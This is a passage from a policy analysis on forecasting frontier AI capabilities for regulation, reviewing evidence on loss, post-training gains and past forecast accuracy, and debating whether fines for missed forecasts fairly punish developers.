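OpenAI's record offers little support for converting loss into ability with a stable rule, even an imperfect one. From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose steeply while loss hardly moved. Cotra, Denain and a colleague calculated that in early 2026 loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before. Ability did not start rising correspondingly faster. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither the ECI nor a similar index from METR shows a break at that point. A rule that converted loss into ability at a constant rate would have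 forecast too little ability in the first period and too much in the second.

In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers offer a possible explanation. They argue that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If OpenAI's models improved at first mainly in using tokens and later mainly in pretraining, their scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR describes the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research. Another possible explanation is that the loss data are misleading. Mowshowitz mentions that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

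### Progress at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the most direct estimate of how much models improve when pretraining loss stays the same. It appeared on 30 November 2026, between the two companies' articles, and covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

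Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on web pages, code and other text that was too recent to have been in any model's training data, and corrected for differences in how models divide text into tokens. The next step was to fit a simple formula:

ECI score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly improvement among models with equally good pretraining as measured by perplexity, was 6.9 ECI points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the total improvement among the best open-weight reasoning models, which was 13.3 points a year. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and the kind of text Ivanov used to measure perplexity made little difference.

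If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A forecast that predicted a base model's loss perfectly but assumed last year's post-training would also be about 7 points too low. Epoch AI estimates that the overall frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so this error equals about five months of progress.

Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so neatly, especially to a world where a limit has made post-training the main way to compete. The sample is also small, and every model in it already reasons step by step, so the estimate leaves out the jump that came with the first reasoning models. The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months apart from perplexity, so the 7 points mix larger training budgets with new ideas. Claude Sonnet's gain of 10.5 points in eight months is about 16 a year with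 no change in loss. The two indices differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress at a fixed loss can be more than twice as fast as Ivanov's average when a developer changes its methods.

### The most that a given amount of compute can reach

A forecaster who can't tell how well a developer will do the post-training could instead predict the best result that anyone is likely to get. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* does this with about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers drew a line that 98% of post-trained models should fall below:

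upper limit = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute and σ is the S-shaped function. The limit starts at y₀ for very small models and levels off at y₀ + L for very large ones. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on a set of hard maths problems and 42% on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions).

The researchers tested whether the line lasts by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the share of new models below the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the maths problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models were above the line in the earliest comparison. The line for maths kept rising from one period to the next.

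Base models show the same split. They already scored close to the upper limit on a test that depends heavily on knowledge, so post-training had little to add, but they scored far below it on maths and instruction-following. Pachocki's idea that post-training harnesses what a model learned in pretraining therefore describes knowledge better than maths. Hacking is probably more like maths, since it takes many steps and a program can check the result, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning.

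This is the most useful of the forecasts from compute for a regulator, because it concerns finished models and estimates the high end of their performance. But its record is short. The main tests covered only one period ahead, amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, and open models released by March 2025. The researchers also compared the line with later open models, but only for the hard maths problems. They warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the whole line. Compute also limits capability less firmly than it once did. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one run.

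### Which gains the developer chooses

Some of these gains are much easier to predict than others. Nobody could have predicted from pretraining loss that o1 would score 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. But OpenAI chose to put the model through large-scale reinforcement learning, and a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out a training stage the developer has already planned. A developer can state in advance how much compute it will use for reinforcement learning, which tools the model will have and how many tokens it may use per answer. It can also commit to staying below those amounts.

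In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to cap the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, with exemptions for work such as narrow safety research. They would rather count some harmless activities than miss some that speed up progress, because companies would have an incentive to relabel their work. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing the field as a whole, but it is a weakness if the aim is to keep one model within its forecast, because a better prompt or scaffold can take the model past it with almost no compute.

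A developer can choose how much post-training to do without knowing how much effect it will have. If it triples its reinforcement learning, for example, it may not know whether to expect 3 more points or 8. It can estimate the gain from smaller runs, as it does for pretraining, but outsiders have far less published evidence for judging this estimate than for judging a pretraining one.

Some gains are new to a developer but not to its competitors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger points out that this acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same technique reached Anthropic later.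 Others attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents helping its researchers. If nostalgebraist is right, a forecast made in early 2025 by extending Anthropic's own trend would have missed the change, even though OpenAI's earlier acceleration was a good reason to allow for it.

That leaves methods that nobody had invented when the developer made its forecast. Forecasters can't name these methods, but they can use past results to help correct for their average effect. Adding Ivanov's 7 points for each year between forecast and release would be a crude start, because that figure mixes so much together. Forecasters can't correct only for how far the actual effect departs from the average. New methods also stop being an excuse once the developer discovers them, even halfway through development, because it can choose whether to use them and revise its forecast before it does.

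Responsibility is hardest to assign when outside users improve a model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit tools, fine-tuning and the length of answers, and can monitor what customers build. If it publishes the parameters, it gives up that control, although publishing them was its own decision. SB 1047 would have required developers to account for outside fine-tuning in advance.

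With enough testing, a regulator could divide a forecast's error into these parts. In the hypothetical example below, a developer forecasts an ECI score of 150, and the model eventually reaches 165.

| What the tester measures | Score | Points added | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new base model with the post-training planned at the time of the forecast | 153 | 3 | Misjudging a known plan |
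| The same methods with three times the planned reinforcement learning | 158 | 5 | The developer's later choice |
| Methods invented after the forecast | 162 | 4 | Discovery |
| Outside users' tools, six months after release | 165 | 3 | Other people's work |

Five of the 15 points came from choices the developer made and could have announced beforehand. Another 3 are ordinary forecasting error, some of which better methods might have removed. The remaining 7 came from discoveries and outsiders, and a sensible allowance for progress would have covered some of them.

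The exact split depends on the order of the tests, because a new method may add more to a heavily trained model than to a lightly trained one. The first row also requires the developer to post-train the new base model a second time, with a recipe it has already abandoned. That was cheap when fine-tuning took 1% of the compute, but it could be a major expense for a reasoning model. A regulator would probably have to accept a test on a smaller model from the same family.

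## How past forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Most published forecasts of AI capabilities predict how well the world's best system will do by a certain date. A law that binds a developer before training instead needs a forecast of what one planned model will be able to do. OpenAI's registered prediction of GPT-4's programming scores is still the main public example. Developers make other forecasts of this kind but keep them private. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see its forecasts of a future model's results, according to a METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but outsiders cannot check their accuracy.

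A forecast for the whole field can be wrong because, for example, companies spend more than expected or release models sooner. A developer forecasting its own model's capabilities already knows its budget and schedule, so these sources of error do not affect its forecast. Legislators therefore cannot use the public record to estimate how large a developer's errors would be, but the record does show in which direction well-informed people have tended to be wrong.

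### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, made up of experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

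These four results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because three involved maths or general knowledge and the same advances probably helped with all of them. But the participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's but did not beat the formula either. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Even so, a regulator could reasonably ask a developer to show that its forecasts are more accurate than such a formula.

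The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched publicly in November 2025 with 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer its questions. The panel works in waves and sometimes repeats a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, in which panelists gave new answers to a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

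Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events a year later. The table's figures come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath consists of very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro of competitive programming problems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

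| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

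Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and the best model came close to that more than three years early.

By Todd's count, three of five formal forecasts fell within their stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. This is a small sample, scored by the person who made the forecasts, in an essay arguing that nearly everyone underestimated AI. The tournament is better evidence because its organisers wrote the questions in advance and scored every one with a known answer. Both records suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress.

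Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

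Experts who answered nearer the time did little better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 4% a year if spread evenly, but the apparent Navier–Stokes solution came within a year. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027, having expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

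Many laws require developers to act reasonably, and courts often judge this by what other professionals believed at the time. In 2025 a developer could have cited a survey of more than 1,000 researchers as evidence that an ability was decades away. A forecast that matches the expert consensus can therefore give a regulator almost no protection.

One similar case is closer to the dangers that safety laws address. In a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected AI to cross a biosecurity-related threshold after 2030, but models had already crossed it in early 2025. Better knowledge of existing models would have corrected that error without any forecasting.

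### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% after more data came in.

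Programming was one area where forecasts were too high. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. *AI 2027* predicted a top score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of that year, but the actual top score was 81%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests giving such overestimates little weight. On one benchmark where the survey's forecasts were too high, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, though no single model solved that many. The remaining gap might have been due to chance.

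As Todd points out, *AI 2027* described its writers' single most likely path, which was faster than their median. Even so, its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. A developer's public statements may therefore need a different correction from an independent expert's forecast. Statements made to attract investors are also a poor guide to what the same company would tell a regulator who could fine it.

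A written forecast can be ambiguous if it exists in more than one version. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. A forecast with legal consequences would need a single authoritative version, filed with the formula and data behind it.

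### A forecast with a tested method

In February 2025 Apollo Research and outside collaborators forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified using a method they had first tested on older models. They left out training compute, because companies no longer published it for most frontier models, and used release dates. The method has two steps:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The rating works like a chess rating and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers fitted the first line to the best models at each date, then used the S-shaped function σ to turn ratings into test scores.

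To test this and five other methods, they took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. This is a fair imitation of real forecasting because each prediction uses only earlier results. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in points out of 100.

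| How the method reached a benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute did in both two-step methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But even the smallest error here is about twice the 4-point error that Bhagia and colleagues achieved by extrapolating from small models with the same design. An outsider who knows only the release date should expect to be much less accurate than a developer who can run experiments.

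The researchers predicted that in early 2026 a model would score about 55% with a simple scaffold and 85% to 87% with the best available one. By the end of 2025 the best system had reached 81%, which was 4 to 6 points below the higher forecast and well within the method's typical error. Some of the researchers had expected the forecast to be too low because it didn't account for the extra computing time that reasoning models use.

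The low-elicitation forecast is harder to evaluate because it assumed a simple scaffold and a model that did not use extra computing time to reason, and by 2026 leading models reasoned by default. The gap between the two forecasts also shows how much test conditions affect scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' own scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

The forecasts of when models would reach a given level had very wide ranges. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the Apollo Research summary gives December 2026 as the likely date for a score of 90% with good elicitation, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029. For matching human experts at machine-learning research tasks, the range was August 2025 to May 2033. These ranges reflected how few frontier models there were to learn from, but a developer would be unlikely to fall outside a range of almost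 eight years.

### Why the errors are hard to correct

Recent forecasts have erred mostly by underestimating AI capabilities, at least on maths and longer software tasks. A regulator could correct for a steady bias by adding a fixed margin to forecasts, but this would work only if future errors resembled past ones.

Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether it would stay fast. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, and the faster one continued. Todd also mistakenly treated benchmark points as equal steps. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just begun to solve problems may be closer to solving many than it seems. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports making better forecasts since then.

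In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that models might be completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by that August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that progress had been slower than that. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, but there had been no very large jump. Greenblatt revised the forecast towards slower progress.

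The next models were better than expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did significantly better than its writer had expected, and that Opus 4.6 did so again, even after those expectations had been adjusted for the first surprise. Later in 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, whereas Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Mowshowitz.

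The team behind *AI 2027* also moved its forecasts later, after finding progress slower than in its scenario, and then moved them earlier again. One of these forecasts is for when AI will be so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after the previous forecast. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Todd cites the team's work for an estimate that events had gone 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

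These revisions were sensible responses to new evidence, and it is good practice to revise forecasts often. But they would be a problem for a law that fixed a standard correction in advance, because a correction based on mid-2025 would have been too small by early 2026.

METR's study of Anthropic shows how large the shortfall could be. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

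Suppose a developer's index had been rising by 15 points a year and then began to rise 1.9 times as fast. A one-year forecast based on the old trend would be 13.5 points too low. The developer might add 13.5 points to its next forecast, but the correct addition is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how its researchers analyse the benchmarks. The correct addition would be 1.5 points at the low end and 28.5 at the high end, so adding 13.5 could leave the forecast 12 points too high or 15 too low.

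The right correction may also differ between companies. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A single industry-wide margin would suit neither a company that had sped up sharply nor one that had not.

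METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, through its help with research. If they are right, the pace of progress depends partly on how good the latest models are, and a correction based on older models will tend to underestimate progress. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year, but if one appeared, a correction that assumed continued acceleration would overestimate progress.

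### When nobody can measure the outcome

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, made a forecast in January 2026 that became hard to score within two months. Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the task length would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The best model at the time of the forecast managed about five hours.

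In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Cotra's forecast for the end of the year was much too low and suggested more than 100 hours instead. But METR's 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model with that result had been the best at the end of the year, it would have been impossible to tell whether Cotra's original forecast was too high, too low or right.

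The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. It had only 19 that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A test also becomes worse at revealing underestimates, the forecasting errors that matter most for safety, as models approach its maximum score. If a model is forecast to score 90% and scores 99%, the forecast appears to be only 9 points too low, however much more the model could do on harder tasks.

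METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in METR's November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, find that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, a model designs a test of AI abilities, and METR's researchers grade the test. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nonetheless "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

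A grade such as "borderline" is much harder to forecast than a percentage, and two careful graders may disagree about it. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on tasks graded this way to remain hard to establish. Tests that are easier to forecast are not a safe substitute. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

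Researchers can also forecast one quantity and later measure another. In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median estimate was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. METR later found at Anthropic that the growth rate of benchmark scores had roughly doubled. This finding is relevant to the forecasts but cannot show whether they were right.

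Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a human two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who measured the trend while models were improving within the two-to-30-minute range would have overestimated how fast they would improve after that.

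*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November 2026 post by a pseudonymous researcher, suggests that the trend for the whole field is more reliable than the figure for any one model. The reanalysis allows for uncertainty in how long humans take to do each task. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at eight hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours.

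Much of that error would cancel out if the developer's forecast and the regulator's test used the same tasks and the same human completion times, but not if the evaluator changed them between the forecast and the test. The AI Futures Project lists METR's move to a new version of its time-horizon test among the reasons it revised its own forecast dates. A law could require the same version throughout, but a model might then exceed what the test can measure before anyone could score the forecast.

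## Whether penalties for missed forecasts punish luck

Even the most careful developer will sometimes build a model that is more capable than it forecast. A critic of penalties for such misses can argue as follows:

1. Much of the error in capability forecasts is irreducible.
2. A regulator who looks only at whether a forecast missed cannot distinguish bad luck from poor work.
3. Punishing bad luck is unfair and does little to deter careless forecasting.
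4. The law should therefore not penalise misses.

The conclusion is sound for a fine based on a single missed forecast. But the claim about deterrence is mostly wrong, and the claim about irreducible error matters less than it seems.

### How much of the error is luck

Some forecast error is clearly luck, such as the effect of random seeds or of training methods that nobody has invented yet. But developers could avoid much of the rest, for example by repeating their small training runs, as van Adrichem and colleagues did, and by accounting for reinforcement learning they have already planned.

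Nobody has measured what share of a frontier developer's forecasting error is irreducible, which would require comparing the developer's forecasts with the best ones anyone could have made from the same information. The irreducible share is probably small for pretraining loss and large for a dangerous ability that smaller models don't show at all.

A miss is an outcome outside the forecast's range, so irreducible error need not cause more misses if developers state their uncertainty honestly. Suppose two developers each give 90% ranges, and one forecasts a target with twice as much irreducible error. If both are well calibrated, the ranges for the harder target will be twice as wide, and both developers will miss 10% of the time. A developer whose 90% ranges miss 40% of the time over a long period has been overconfident, however hard its target was.

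A weakness of this defence of penalties is that developers could avoid nearly all misses by giving uselessly wide ranges. A law that fined misses would also have to give them a reason to keep their ranges narrow, for example by requiring precautions whenever the top of the range reaches the threshold.

### What a regulator can learn from one miss

An example with invented numbers shows how often a fine would fall on a developer that had done nothing wrong. Suppose developers forecast a model's score out of 100, and a miss is a score more than 10 points above the forecast. Careful developers' forecasts are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 8 points in their errors. Careless developers' forecasts are 5 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. All the errors follow a bell curve.

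A careful developer misses when the error is at least 1.25 standard deviations (10/8) above the average, which happens about 11% of the time. A careless one misses when it is at least 0.5 standard deviations ((10 − 5)/10) above the average, which happens about 31% of the time. If 80 out of 100 developers are careful and each of the 100 makes one forecast, about eight careful developers and six careless ones will miss. Careful developers therefore receive about 58% of the penalties, even though each is about a third as likely to miss as a careless one.

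A missed forecast is still evidence of carelessness. In this example, it raises the probability that the developer was careless from 20% to 42%. That is a good reason to investigate, but 42% is below "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in civil cases.

The 58% figure depends heavily on how many developers are careful. If only half were, careful developers would receive 26% of the penalties, and if all were, they would receive 100%. A high figure therefore supports the complaint about fairness but not the one about deterrence, since the penalty may be the reason so many developers are careful.

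### Why a longer record may not help

A regulator could wait and judge each developer on the average error of several forecasts. Averaging tends to cancel out luck but not bias. With ten independent forecasts, the standard deviation of the average error falls to about 2.5 points for careful developers and 3.2 for careless ones. The table compares this approach with some others, again assuming that 80% of developers are careful.

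| What the regulator penalises | Careful developers penalised | Careless developers penalised | Share of penalties that fall on careful developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast more than 10 points too low | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| One forecast more than 20 points too low | 0.6% | 7% | 27% |
| Average of three independent forecasts more than 4 points too low | 19% | 57% | 58% |
| Average of ten independent forecasts more than 4 points too low | 6% | 62% | 27% |
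| The same average of ten, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 25% | 55% | 64% |

Judging developers on ten independent forecasts would be a great improvement. Penalising only very large single misses reduces careful developers' share of the penalties just as much, but lets 93% of careless developers go unpenalised.

Frontier developers make too few large training runs for judging them on a series of forecasts to work well. A company that trained two frontier models a year would need five years to make ten forecasts, and by then its methods and many of its staff would have changed. With three forecasts, careful developers would receive the same share of the penalties as they would with one. A regulator could not solve this by counting ten benchmark scores for a single model as ten forecasts, because a model that is stronger than expected will tend to beat its forecast on most of them.

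Correlated errors can make the remedy worse than useless. If each forecast has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n forecasts is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance of the average error across ten forecasts is a tenth of σ² if the errors are independent, but 55% of σ² if they have a correlation of 0.5. Most of the luck then remains, and because the cut-off has dropped from 10 points to 4, the regulator would penalise a quarter of careful developers. Such a correlation is plausible because one company's forecasts usually rely on the same formulas, data and assumptions about post-training.

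Different companies' errors can also be correlated. If a new training method made every model 5 points better than forecast throughout the period, the ten-forecast rule would penalise 65% of careful developers. The regulator could subtract the industry's average error before judging anyone, but this would excuse avoidable mistakes that the whole industry made.

### Whether fines that punish luck still deter

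A fine can deter carelessness even if many of the companies that pay it are blameless. With a $50 million fine in the single-forecast example, a careful developer would pay an average of $5.3 million per forecast and a careless one $15.4 million. A developer would therefore have good reason to spend up to $10 million on becoming careful.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that a fixed fine should equal the extra harm from taking slightly more risk, divided by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. The common advice is to divide the harm an offence causes by the chance of punishment. If carelessness adds $20 million of expected harm and raises the chance of a fine by about 20 percentage points, the right fine is about $99 million. Dividing by the careless developer's 31% chance of a fine would give only $65 million, which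 is too low because careful developers risk the fine too.

More seriously, a developer can avoid the fine without improving its work. A careless developer that added 10 points to all its forecasts would miss only 7% of the time, less often than a careful developer that reported honestly. This does no harm if higher forecasts lead to more safety precautions. If they only help developers avoid the fine, it mainly gives developers a reason to exaggerate, and regulators learn less from the forecasts.

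### When it is fair to pay for bad luck

Philosophers have long argued about whether people can deserve blame for things outside their control, a problem Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named "moral luck" in 1976. Suppose two drivers are equally careless, and one of them hits a child who runs into the road. Most people blame that driver more, although only chance separates the two. Similarly, successful crimes are punished more severely than failed attempts. The philosopher David Lewis compared this practice to a lottery, which might be fair if equally guilty people faced the same odds. His defence could justify fining only one of two careless developers because its forecast missed, but it doesn't cover a careful developer, which risks a fine despite having done nothing wrong.

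A company can also owe money without deserving blame. Under strict liability, someone who causes harm must pay for it even if they took every reasonable precaution. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why this can be efficient. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises:

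x + p(x) × h

A company that must pay h after every accident has these expected costs, so it has reason to choose that level. It pays more when it is unlucky, but on average it pays only for the harm its activity causes. The court doesn't have to judge whether the company was careful.

The main alternative is negligence, under which a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that this can produce the same level of care as strict liability but too much of the risky activity. Suppose proper care on a training run costs $10 million and still leaves $30 million of expected harm, for a total cost to society of $40 million. If the run is worth $25 million to the company, it would go ahead under negligence, because it would pay only for care, but not under strict liability, because it would also pay for the harm.

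Some legal scholars want to apply strict liability to AI. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and argues that it may not be safe enough even when developers follow the industry's best practices. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think courts could conceivably treat frontier development as abnormally dangerous, but note that courts rarely add activities to that category. They also note that no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

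These arguments support making developers pay for harm, but a missed forecast is not in itself a harm, and strict liability is efficient only if the payment matches the harm. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 70. If a model is forecast to score 30 and scores 45, the forecast misses by 15 points, but the model poses no danger. If another model is forecast to score 65 and scores 72, it crosses the threshold, but the 7-point error is too small to count as a miss. Under a fine for misses, only the developer of the first model would pay, although the second model is the dangerous one.

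A law could try to charge developers for the risk they create. Weil proposes extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe. If there were 1,000 such warnings for every catastrophe, courts could use the damages to deter harms 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure. With only ten warnings per catastrophe, they could not deter the most extreme harms. A model unexpectedly crossing a capability threshold could be another, more frequent kind of warning. But nobody can yet say how much risk 12 extra points on a hacking test create, especially if the developer notices them in time and keeps the model secure.

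Forecasts would still matter under strict liability because companies choose precautions based on their own risk estimates. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, finds that if the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, the best rule is strict liability with damages above the actual harm. If developers are more optimistic than the public, this is a reason to make them pay more than the cost of any harm they cause, but not to fine them for missed forecasts.

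### Judging the work instead of the result

The obvious way to avoid punishing luck is to judge how well the developer made its forecast. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains that English law holds doctors liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, not for making a choice that turns out to be wrong. Courts compare a doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession and take into account any special knowledge the doctor has. Under this approach, a court would judge a developer's forecast in light of its private experiments as well as published research. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith.

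Courts would have to learn a good deal about forecasting. According to Shavell, a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while one applying negligence must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. The court can't require any part of that care that it can't observe. For example, a developer might try five forecasting methods and report only the lowest result. A court could not tell this from honest work unless the developer had registered its method in advance or kept complete records.

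A developer could not necessarily defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for not repeating its small training runs, even if no other developer repeated theirs.

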